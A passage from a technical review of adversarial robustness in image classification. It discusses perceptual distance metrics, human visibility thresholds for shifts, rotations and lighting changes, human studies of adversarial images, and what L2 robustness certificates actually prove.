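|[f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)]·f(x₂)| ≤ ‖f(x₁ + δ) − f(x₁)‖ ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

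The same reasoning applies to choosing which of two images is closer to an original. If their distances from the original differ by 0.1 and their lists are 0.5 apart, no perturbation of the original with an L2 length below 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 can reverse the choice.

LipSim's guarantee sets a maximum sensitivity for every direction but no minimum. A network that gave every image the same output would satisfy it, even though every distance would be zero. The proof therefore rules out large distances between images that are very close in L2, but images that look completely different can still have a small distance. The protected region is also a sphere in pixel space, so it has the same weakness as any L2 budget.

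In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) criticise both R-LPIPS and LipSim for matching human judgements less well on unattacked images. They start from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and measure the distance between its outputs for two images. One of their training methods, FARE, searches for perturbations of up to 4/255 that move the output furthest, then trains the network to keep its output for the perturbed image close to the original CLIP's output for the clean image. Another, TeCoA, trains CLIP to label perturbed images correctly.

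They tested the metrics on the patches from the LPIPS study and on NIGHTS, a set of computer-generated images with people's judgements of which of two images is more similar to a third. The attacks perturbed the reference image by up to 4/255. The table gives the percentage agreement with people for one size of CLIP.

| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | LPIPS patches, no attack | LPIPS patches, attacked |
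|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.1 | 0.0 | 69.1 | 0.0 |
| CLIP with FARE | 91.1 | 71.8 | 74.1 | 20.3 |

TeCoA did even better on NIGHTS under attack, at 79.1%. Adversarial training raised agreement with people on both sets, although it usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Resistance to attack was much weaker on the patches, where the score was 20.3%, well below the 50% that random guessing would give.

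Croce and colleagues also started from a grey image and altered it until the model's output for it matched the output for a photograph. Ordinary CLIP produced noise, while the FARE version produced a recognisable picture with the right content. This suggests that, with FARE, fewer unrelated images lie at a small distance from a photograph. LipSim's guarantee does not rule out such images.

People in NIGHTS compare images that differ in pose, viewpoint, colour or the number of objects, so the 91.1% on NIGHTS does not measure visibility. Eddoubi et al., Khanmohammadi et al. and Shirian et al. still used ordinary LPIPS in 2025 and 2026.

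## Rotations, shifts and changes of lighting

When a photograph shifts one pixel to the right, almost every value in it can change, but few viewers would notice. *Quantifying image quality in graphics* makes the same point about objects that move by a few pixels, for which most pixel-based metrics give very large errors. Small rotations, enlargements and changes of lighting have similar effects. All of these can cause type I errors, where a change exceeds the norm budget but people can't see it.

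Researchers at the University of Valencia compared six image metrics with human thresholds for noticing rotations, shifts and changes of lighting. On large photographs, every metric reached its own visibility threshold at a rotation 16 to 40 times smaller than the smallest rotation people notice.

### One pixel to the right

A one-pixel shift replaces each pixel's value with its neighbour's, so the size of the change depends on how much neighbouring pixels differ. Take three grey pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Two have vertical stripes with values of 96 and 160, one pixel wide in the first picture and 16 pixels wide in the second. The third is a ramp that gets one step lighter with each column. Suppose each pattern continues beyond the edge of the picture.

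| Picture | Pixels changed | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes 1 pixel wide | All | 64 | 16,384 |
| Stripes 16 pixels wide | 1 in 16 | 64 | 4,096 |
| Smooth ramp | All | 1 | 256 |

Under both norms, the same shift changes the fine stripes 64 times as much as the ramp. For either set of stripes, the L-infinity change is 64 steps, which is eight times the usual budget of 8.

On Zhang and colleagues' screen, which has 120 pixels per degree, the one-pixel stripes are too fine to see, so the picture looks plain grey before and after the shift. The wide stripes are easy to see, but they move by only 0.008 degrees, a third of the smallest displacement threshold in the Valencia study.

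Pixel norms can fall as a shift gets larger. If the fine stripes move by a second pixel, they match the original exactly and every norm drops to zero.

A shift also doesn't follow a straight line in pixel space. Adding the one-pixel change to the fine stripes twice gives values of 224 and 32, which triples their contrast instead of moving them two pixels. Experiments that strengthen a fixed pattern, such as the arrow-key study and the eigen-distortion study, therefore can't test shifts of fine detail by more than a fraction of a pixel.

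A small change in lighting can also use up a norm budget. If the light on a scene dims by 10%, a pixel value of 200 falls to about 191 on a typical screen. This exceeds a budget of 8 steps, but it is hard to notice without the original alongside.

### Human thresholds for affine changes

In the 2024 preprint *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, which they later revised, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues studied shifts, rotations, enlargements and changes in the colour of the light. These are affine changes. The first three move the pixels by a linear rule, and the last applies a linear rule to the colour values.

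The researchers took one set of human thresholds from earlier psychophysics, which mostly used simple synthetic patterns, and measured another with photographs from ImageNet.

| Change | Earlier studies | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, in degrees of the visual field | 0.024 | 0.23 ± 0.10 |
| Rotation, in degrees of angle | 3 | 3.6 ± 1.5 |
| Enlargement | 3% | 3% ± 2% |

The thresholds for rotation and enlargement agree well, but the threshold for shifts is about ten times higher with photographs. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues attribute this difference to the conditions of the earlier experiment, which were close to those for hyperacuity, people's ability to judge the position of simple targets very precisely. A later study with small striped patches found a threshold of 0.12 degrees.

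The task may also have raised the threshold for shifts. In the paper's procedure, an observer sees the original and the altered image and has to choose the altered one. The threshold is the strength of the alteration at which 75% of choices are correct. A tilted horizon often shows which photograph was rotated, but a shifted photograph can look as natural as the original, so an observer could see that the two differ and still have to guess which one was shifted.

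For lighting, the researchers measured thresholds in four colour directions away from white and fitted an ellipse to them. The ellipse is longer from yellow to blue than from red to green. Its shape closely matches that of MacAdam's ellipses near white, but it is about five times as large. A difference in size is expected because MacAdam measured the scatter of colour matches, not detection thresholds.

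### Giving each metric a visibility threshold

Most metrics give a distance above zero for any change, so they have no built-in visibility threshold. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues used three steps to set a threshold for each metric.

First, they put all the metrics on a common scale, using human ratings of distorted images from TID2013. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0, for no visible distortion, to 1, for the worst in the collection. For each metric, they then fitted a curve

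D = a·d^b,

where d is the metric's distance and D is the rescaled rating. The constants a and b differ from metric to metric.

They then measured where on this scale people start to see a difference. Five observers each compared originals with distorted images 15 times at each of 20 levels of D, making 1,500 choices in total. The observers were right 75% of the time at D = 0.44 ± 0.05.

Finally, they converted 0.44 back into each metric's units and found the rotation, shift or enlargement that produced this distance on average over 250 images. The threshold is 0.020 for root-mean-square pixel error (RMSE), or about 5 steps out of 255. The LPIPS threshold is 0.017, far below the 0.5 that Ghazanfari and colleagues treated as the point where people notice a change.

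The second step assumes that a rating of 0.44 marks the visibility threshold for every kind of distortion. A norm budget relies on the same kind of assumption. If people detect blur at a rating of 0.35 and noise at 0.5, then 0.44 is wrong for both. Such differences probably can't explain a 16-fold error in rotation, but they could explain some of the smaller mismatches.

### Which metrics matched people

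Besides RMSE, SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS, the study tested PerceptNet, a network modelled on the early stages of human vision and trained on quality ratings, and PIM, a network trained on video frames a moment apart. The table gives their thresholds on ImageNet photographs.

| | Shift (degrees) | Rotation (degrees) | Enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.23 | 3.6 | 3% |
| RMSE | 0.036 | 0.19 | 0.80% |
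| SSIM | 0.033 | 0.15 | 0.74% |
| LPIPS | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.86% |
| DISTS | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.81% |
| PerceptNet | 0.036 | 0.22 | 0.82% |
| PIM | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.9% |

Every metric is too sensitive to all three changes. DISTS and PIM count as matching people on shifts because the human threshold falls within their wide margins of error (±0.15 and ±0.13). This criterion favours metrics with uncertain thresholds. No metric matched people on rotation or enlargement, either here or on the photographs in TID2013.

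Some metrics did match people on rotation for small images. On CIFAR-10 thumbnails, PerceptNet's threshold was 3.6 degrees, the same as the human threshold. Image size may explain such matches, because the same rotation moves the edge of a large picture by more pixels than the edge of a small one. RMSE reaches its threshold at 1.1 degrees on CIFAR-10, which moves the middle of each side by 0.3 pixels. On TID2013 photographs, which are 512 pixels wide, it reaches its threshold at 0.10 degrees, which moves the middle of the left and right sides by about 0.45 pixels. Both shifts are less than half a pixel, whereas a rotation of 3.6 degrees moves the same sides of a TID2013 photograph by 16 pixels.

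For changes of lighting, by contrast, PIM came closest to the human ellipses on large photographs and DISTS on small images, but plain RMSE was second on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. PerceptNet did worst on both collections of large photographs. Its first layers turned every picture greenish, and its ellipse pointed in the wrong direction.

*Response to Affine Transforms of Image Distance Metrics and Humans* (Daudén-Oliver, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues, 2025) tested the same six metrics with changes well above threshold. For five photographs, it compared the metrics with human response curves, which show how perceived difference grows with the strength of a change. For rotation, RMSE, LPIPS and PIM each ranked the photographs in nearly the opposite order to people, with a correlation of −0.90, but with only five photographs that correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The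 metrics' curves for rotation, shifts and scaling were nearly straight, like the human ones, so their errors are mainly in how strongly they respond.

### Sensitivity per unit of pixel error

Degrees of rotation and percentages of enlargement have no common unit, so Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also expressed each human threshold as a pixel error. They define sensitivity as

S = 1 / ‖x − T(x)‖₂,

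where T(x) is the image x after a change that is just noticeable. The less pixel error a change has when people first notice it, the more sensitive they are to it.

On the large photographs, people were most sensitive to enlargement, followed by shifts, rotation, red-green lighting and yellow-blue lighting. The order was the same on the small images, except that rotation came before shifts. Lighting changes therefore produced more pixel error than any geometric change before people noticed them. An L2 budget low enough to exclude visible enlargements would also exclude many yellow-blue changes that nobody can see.

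A metric's sensitivity to a change is how steeply its distance rises with pixel error. On TID2013, PerceptNet was most sensitive to enlargement, followed by rotation, shifts, yellow-blue lighting and red-green lighting. Two neighbouring pairs are swapped relative to the human order, but like people, PerceptNet was more sensitive to geometric changes than to lighting. On ImageNet, SSIM, LPIPS and PIM were most sensitive to yellow-blue lighting, the change people were least sensitive to. RMSE can't rank the changes because it gives equal pixel errors equal distances.

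The same idea applies to any change, not just one at threshold. Hepburn and colleagues, who include two members of the Valencia team, tested whether image statistics could predict the directional sensitivity of five metrics, including LPIPS, DISTS and PIM. A metric's directional sensitivity is its distance divided by the L2 distance. The researchers took 48,046 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and added noise with an L2 length of about 1 to each image ten times. They used PixelCNN++, a generative model, to estimate how probable each image was as a natural picture.

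| Information used | Average correlation with sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Probability of the noisy image | 0.73 |
| The same, plus the contrast of the original | 0.79 |
| All the statistics, in a flexible model | 0.85 |

The metrics were generally more sensitive to noise in probable images, which tend to be smooth, than in cluttered ones, which is the pattern masking would produce.

These correlations are for metrics, and people agreed with one another more closely. In a small check with six observers and 30 images, one observer's ranking of how visible the noise was had a correlation of 0.92 with the combined ranking of the other five. The metrics and the probability-based formulas reached only about 0.7 to 0.8.

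The study also provides little evidence about direction, despite the name of the ratio. Each noise pattern was random, and in an image with 3,072 values a random pattern mixes so many directions that the ten patterns for one image should give similar sensitivities. Most of the variation must therefore come from differences between images. A formula could predict this variation well and still fail to predict whether people notice a shift sooner than noise of the same length.

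People are most sensitive to stripes of about 3 cycles per degree, but in another of the paper's tests, LPIPS and PIM responded most to much finer ones. This may help explain why metrics exaggerate shifts, because a small shift changes pixel values most where there is fine detail.

### Attacks that move pixels

An attacker can use the gap between pixel error and visibility by moving pixels instead of adding noise. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2017 that small rotations and shifts can fool classifiers, and the StAdv attack moves each pixel by its own small amount. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) combines such changes with additive noise and uses LPIPS and SSIM to judge the results.

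They prove that combining the two kinds of change can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose noise may change a value by up to 8 steps and a pixel may move by up to 0.4 pixels in each direction. If a pixel's neighbours all differ from it by less than 10 steps, moving it changes its value by less than 2 × 0.4 × 10 = 8 steps, so noise can change it more. If a pixel beside a sharp edge differs from a side neighbour by more than 20 steps, moving it can change its value by more than 0.4 × 20 = 8 steps, which is more than noise can. A combined attack can use noise on the first pixel and movement on the second.

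The main experiments limited noise to 8 steps, rotations to 7.5 degrees, shifts to 3.2 pixels and StAdv movements to 1.6 pixels. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on noise attacks correctly classified 38.1% of images under noise and 58.9% under rotation and shifts. Its accuracy was 18.7% under noise, rotation and shifts together, and 5.4% under noise and StAdv together.

The next table shows attacks on a classifier trained against both noise and StAdv. The distances use the paper's scaling, which multiplies LPIPS by 1,000 and 1 − SSIM by 100.

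| Noise limit (steps) | Movement limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 36.1% | 2.83 | 1.79 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 | 3.63 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 | 2.75 |

Adding a little movement to the noise made the attack stronger and slightly reduced both distances. In a separate test, Jordan and colleagues removed the limits and minimised LPIPS directly. Noise alone and noise with movement both always fooled a classifier trained on noise attacks, but adding movement cut the LPIPS distance by about a third.

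Jordan and colleagues reason that if people overlook small amounts of noise and small movements separately, they probably overlook them together. This may not hold near the threshold of visibility. For example, if people notice changes at a distance of 1 or more, they would miss either of two changes with a distance of 0.9. But if those changes are at right angles under a local metric, their combined distance is √(0.9² + 0.9²), or about 1.27, which people would notice.

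The experiments didn't test human viewers either, and the limit of 7.5 degrees for rotation is about twice the threshold that Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured. An LPIPS limit would remove many of these visible rotations, but also invisible ones. On ImageNet photographs, a limit at LPIPS's visibility threshold would typically exclude rotations of more than 0.15 degrees. The visibility of an irregular movement may also depend on its pattern. *A transformation-aware perceptual image metric* (Kellnhofer, Ritschel and colleagues, 2015) proposes transformation entropy as a measure of how complex a field of movements is, and uses it to compare images that are out of alignment. A whole-picture shift has the simplest possible field, because every pixel moves by the same amount, while StAdv can move neighbouring pixels in different directions.

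## Small perturbations that change what people report seeing

Small shifts and rotations can exceed a norm budget without anyone noticing them, while some perturbations that stay within a budget change what people say a picture shows.

Some experimenters ask people to name what they see, and look for perturbations that make them name something else. Others make people choose between two answers and look for a shift in their choices, which can occur even if nobody would mistake a picture of a cat for a picture of a truck. Neither test measures whether people notice that the image has changed.

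To separate the effects of a perturbation's direction and size, experimenters need a second perturbation with the same norm. If people respond differently to the two, size under that norm can't explain the difference.

### Equal norms, different answers

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) made this comparison for three norms in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Each of their 399 participants labelled 25 images from either CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, choosing from ten labels. Each person saw either clean images or one of two altered versions, so nobody could compare an image with its original.

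The researchers designed one altered version to fool only a classifier and the other to mislead people as well. The classifiers were networks that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The last three columns show how often participants gave the correct label.

| Norm and images | Size of change | Participants | Clean | Designed to fool the classifier | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
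| L0, MNIST | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For CIFAR-10, nearly the same algorithm produced both versions, favouring high SSIM similarity to the original in one and low similarity in the other. The L2 comparison is the better controlled of the two because the algorithm rescaled every perturbation to a length of exactly 6, so the gap between 89% and 57% must come from the pattern of the change.

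For the digits, a member of the team edited 75 images by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels in each. Most participants gave the wrong label for every edited digit. They were nearly as confident as people who saw the clean digits (4.19 against 4.47 on a five-point scale), so they evidently saw a different digit. On the misleading CIFAR-10 images, confidence fell from above 4.3 to about 3, so many of those participants probably couldn't tell what the picture showed.

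The CIFAR-10 limits are large by current standards. An L-infinity norm of 0.1 is about 25 steps, three times the usual limit, and an L2 norm of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's limit. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 limit themselves because they found no published limit for invisible changes. They acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people.

### When a classifier should change its answer

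A perfectly robust classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation of an image up to a set size. If one of those perturbations makes a 3 look like a 5 to people, the classifier still answers 3, and its robustness causes the error. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example.

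Suppose that people read an image of a 3 as a 5 after a change with a norm of 5 in one direction, but still read it as a 3 after a change with a norm of 20 in another. No single limit on the size of the changes a classifier should resist would then suit both directions. If the classifier resists only changes smaller than 5, it may fail on a change of 10 in the second direction, although people still see a 3. If it resists every change up to 10, it must answer "3" for the image that people read as a 5.

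A distance would solve this problem if every image with the original's label were closer to the original than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because a program could use the distance to label any image by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

This condition is much stricter than requiring the distance to be constant at the visibility threshold. Two 3s in very different handwriting would have to be closer together than a 3 and a 5 that differ by one stroke. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a distance that predicts what people notice.

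To test classifiers on such images, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that altered 100 MNIST digits for each norm. For each digit, it found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

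| Alteration | Digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| L0, by program (about 26 pixels) | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At the 0.4 limit, the handmade changes succeeded more than twice as often as the program's, so the limit alone does not determine what people see.

One of the classifiers came with a proof that it would keep the correct label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 altered digits at that limit, the classifier matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63%. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes the original label is still correct even when people no longer read the digit that way.

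Undefended classifiers agreed with people more often on these images than defended ones did. When an L0 alteration had changed people's answer, an undefended network agreed with the new answer 80% of the time, compared with 38% for a network built to resist L0 attacks.

An L-infinity limit of 0.4 allows each pixel to change by up to 102 steps out of 255, which would be very large for a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers could resist large perturbations.

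For photographs, they give an illustration rather than an experiment. In one copy of a photograph, they replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19. In another, they add random noise with the same norm, and the goldfinch is still clearly visible. They call the noise imperceptible, but viewers might well notice it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 19 on a 224 by 224 photograph is a root-mean-square change of about 12 steps on the 0 to 255 scale.

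### Choices after a brief glimpse

Hand edits and pasted pineapples add visible shapes to an image, but the perturbations that fool ordinary networks usually look like meaningless noise. Researchers have tested whether these perturbations also influence people.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), 38 people saw photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise that interrupted their processing of the image. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers limited the perturbations to 32 steps, a size they chose to be large enough to see. They used an algorithm to design perturbations that would fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blur of peripheral vision.

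For comparison, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. Flipping leaves every pixel norm unchanged. They had reduced the photographs' range of pixel values so that no perturbation would be clipped. The upright perturbations fooled two other networks 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed those networks' answers on less than 1.5% of images.

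People also made more errors with the upright perturbations, but the difference was much smaller. Accuracy was lower with the upright version than with the flipped one for 22 of 35 participants shown cats and dogs, 16 of 24 shown spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 shown broccoli and cabbage. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and group sizes, probably using the same data. They estimate that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval).

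A perturbation could increase errors just by hiding a cat's ears, without making the cat look like a dog, and a flipped copy would hide a different part of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test with unlimited viewing time, and people still made more errors with upright perturbations than with flipped ones (13.5% against 8.9%). The researchers accept that hidden details may explain some of the original effect.

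Elsayed and colleagues addressed this problem in another test. They altered a picture of, for example, an aeroplane to make networks classify it as either a cat or a dog, with perturbations limited to 40 steps. Participants then had to choose between those two wrong labels. Hiding part of an aeroplane gives people no general reason to prefer "dog" to "cat", but they chose the targeted label more than half the time. The result was similar for the other two pairs of labels. The perturbations evidently contained some features of the target class that people could detect, though participants could choose "dog" without believing that the aeroplane was one.

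### Choices with unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. Online participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose, with no time limit, the one that looked more like a given object. The table shows how far their choices exceeded the 50% expected from guessing, averaged over the four perturbation limits. The objects in the table are examples.

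| First version | Second version | Participants | Excess over 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat altered to look more like a cat to networks | Same cat altered to look less like one | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat" | Same object with the mirror image of that perturbation | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object altered towards "cat" | Same object altered towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

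The comparison with mirrored perturbations controls for norm most strictly, because mirroring preserves every pixel norm. But the two versions were not equally visible. In a separate check, people judged images with the original perturbations to be more distorted than images with the mirrored ones. Masking may explain part of this difference.

However, Veerabadran and colleagues found that people did not choose based on how distorted the pictures looked. The cat-and-truck comparison is further evidence that they responded to the target class. The question alternated between "more like a cat" and "more like a truck", and people's choices changed with it even though the pictures were the same. Someone who always picked the more distorted picture would have scored 50% on average.

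The effect is small but reliable. In the cat-and-truck experiment, people chose the picture that matched the question 52% of the time when the perturbation was limited to 2 steps. They would get the same score if the perturbation determined 4% of their choices and they guessed the rest. A network not used to make the perturbations scored 85.3% on the same kind of choice.

These perturbations also did not change what people thought the pictures showed. When participants labeled single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps.

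The direction of the perturbation mattered again when Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from two networks at the same limit of 16 steps. They used a convolutional network, which applies small filters across an image, and a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. People more often chose the self-attention network's perturbations as closer to the target object. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference for an image rose slightly with the strength of the edges (a correlation of 0.16).

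### How closely people agree with networks

Forced choices can also make people and networks seem more alike than they are. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people images that networks label confidently but that look meaningless at first sight. In one experiment, participants matched 48 such images to 48 labels, and about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

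*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) shows that this figure counts people who hardly ever agreed with the network. Someone choosing at random would match the network on one image out of 48 on average. Anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, and so did half of those with exactly one match. Someone choosing at random has a (47/48)⁴⁸, or 36%, chance of no matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, which leaves a 26% chance of two or more. Adding half of the 37% to the 26% means that about 45% of people choosing at random would count as agreeing.

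On average, participants agreed with the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. None of the 335 people who took part in two versions of the experiment agreed with the network on a majority of images.

People's agreement with the network also depends on which other labels they can choose from. In their own experiment, Dujmović and colleagues showed ten of the images with four labels each. When the wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the wrong labels shared a visible feature with the image, such as an orange curve, agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. People seem to have used colours and shapes to rule out unlikely answers.

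Most of this evidence concerns images made from scratch, so it doesn't refute the results for small changes to photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues' figure of 52% is already an average over choices, so it doesn't exaggerate agreement in the same way. But it doesn't show that people would think of a cat if the question didn't mention one.

In *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, Borji (2022) objects that Elsayed and colleagues used visible perturbations, found a small effect and did not test other distortions such as blur. The later experiments address part of this criticism. They showed an effect at 2 steps, and blur alone can't explain why people's choices between the same two pictures depended on which question they were asked, but the effect remains small.

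### Attacks on robust networks

Perturbations affect people much more when they are designed to fool an adversarially trained network. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports that low-norm perturbations generated with such networks can strongly change which object people see, and can steer them towards a chosen category. Low-norm perturbations generated with ordinary networks did not do this. Whether a low-norm perturbation changes what people see therefore depends on its direction.

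The "wormholes" of the title are short paths through pixel space from an image that people put in one category to an image they put in another. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo don't claim that robust networks find all such paths, or that every path generated with these networks changes the category people report.

The difference probably arises because adversarially trained networks respond more to smooth colour and shading than to unstructured noise, as Feather and colleagues found. To fool these networks, an attacker has to change features that people also use to recognise objects.

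### The human limit on CIFAR-10

Better defences may therefore lead to attacks that also mislead people, even at the usual budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a classifier that correctly labelled 73.71% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They then examined the 2,629 images it got wrong.

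Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of 2,629 difficult images, then the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions. If the three people would have labelled the other 7,371 images in the test set correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, which implies that they were right on about 64% of the difficult images.

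People would have made some of these errors without the attack. The paper reports that their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, so their clean accuracy was about 85% if the 25% is a proportion, or 89% if it means percentage points. At those rates, they would mislabel roughly 300 to 400 of the 2,629 images even without a perturbation, or 3% to 4% of the whole test set. The attack therefore accounts for only about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points that people lost.

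Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer recognisably shows the labelled object. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these (about 284), most raters gave the same wrong answer as the classifier, so the perturbed image seems to have shown a different object. The rest were mostly too ambiguous to label.

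The researchers did not compare these images with random noise of the same size, so they can't separate the effect of direction from the effect of size, which the flipped perturbations make possible. Another weakness is that the raters were members of the team, and the researchers acknowledge that three raters are too few.

These errors limit the score that a classifier can reach without disagreeing with people. The benchmark's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which

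f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255,

where f is the classifier and y is the original label. Suppose a classifier always gives the same answer as a person. It fails on every image for which some allowed perturbation makes the person's answer differ from y. It can do better only by keeping the original label when people no longer see that object, which is the error that Tramèr and colleagues found in robust digit classifiers.

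The 90.46% estimate of this limit is probably too high. AutoAttack searched for perturbations that would fool the network, and a search for perturbations that fool people would find more that do. The calculation also assumes that people make no errors on the other 7,371 images.

Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar figure with a different method. They trained classifiers of different sizes on artificial data of varying amount and quality, then fitted formulas to the results. These formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect artificial data. The agreement is suggestive, but the prediction extends far beyond the experiments. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, and their best classifier used somewhat more than 10²¹.

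They propose removing the 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which would raise their classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated score for people to 96.46%. The list is probably incomplete, though, because attacks on other networks could make other images unrecognisable within the same budget.

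## What a norm bound is for if it does not guarantee invisibility

Researchers have given three reasons for limiting an attacker by a pixel norm: any robust classifier should at least withstand small changes, a norm makes the problem precise enough for comparisons and proofs, and the limit keeps the perturbation invisible. The visibility experiments undermine only the last reason. A norm-bounded result can still be useful when people can see the perturbations, but it describes a region of pixel space that few real attackers have to stay inside.

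### What an L2 certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a set distance of a given one. Unlike a test with AutoAttack, it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Randomized smoothing is a common way to obtain a certificate. A program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs a network on each copy and averages the scores for each label. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the highest average.

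Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, give a short proof of why this works. Let p₁ be the average score of the top label and p₂ that of the runner-up, and convert both with z, the function used earlier to calculate d′. If the noise has standard deviation σ, a perturbation δ can change each converted score by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2‖δ‖₂/σ, so the label stays the same as long as

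‖δ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)·[z(p₁) − z(p₂)].

Suppose σ is 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the average scores are 97.7% for "cat" and 2.3% for "dog". The converted scores are about 2 and −2, so the certified radius is 0.125 × 4 = 0.5.

A CIFAR-10 thumbnail has 3,072 colour values. If a perturbation changes s of them by the same amount a, its L2 length is a√s, so a radius of 0.5 allows the following changes.

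| Pattern | Values changed | Largest change covered (steps out of 255) |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value | 1 | 127.5 |
| One pixel, all three colours | 3 | 73.6 |
| Patch of 8 by 8 pixels | 192 | 9.2 |
| Whole thumbnail | 3,072 | 2.3 |

Within these limits, the smoothed classifier will keep classifying the image as "cat", no matter which values change or in which direction. The program estimates the average scores from random samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A public leaderboard usually requires at least 99.9% confidence, according to *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023).

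The certificate does not separate visible changes from invisible ones. On an enlarged thumbnail, many people would probably notice one pixel changed by 73 steps, but few would notice a brightening of 2.3 steps without the original beside it. The radius also excludes changes that are hard to see, such as dimming the light by 10%, which moves a bright thumbnail about four times as far as the certificate allows.

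A certificate also doesn't show that "cat" is the right answer, so benchmarks count only the images that a classifier labels correctly and has a certificate for. Eiras and colleagues found that, for networks with ordinary smoothing, 51% of the CIFAR-10 test set met both conditions at a radius of 0.5. Some of the other 49% may also be safe from attack, because most practical methods sometimes fail to find a proof for a safe image.

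Mangal and colleagues prove that this share is also a minimum for the classifier's accuracy when an attacker perturbs every image within the radius. Their proof assumes that the correct label never changes inside the ball. That assumption fails at 8/255, where attacks made about 7% of CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable or ambiguous in Bartoldson and colleagues' study. The assumption is safer at an L2 radius of 0.5, which is less than a third of the L2 length those attacks could reach.

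### A minimum requirement

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes robustness to a well-defined class of attacks as a stepping stone to full resistance. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited", but argues that a classifier that fails under it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

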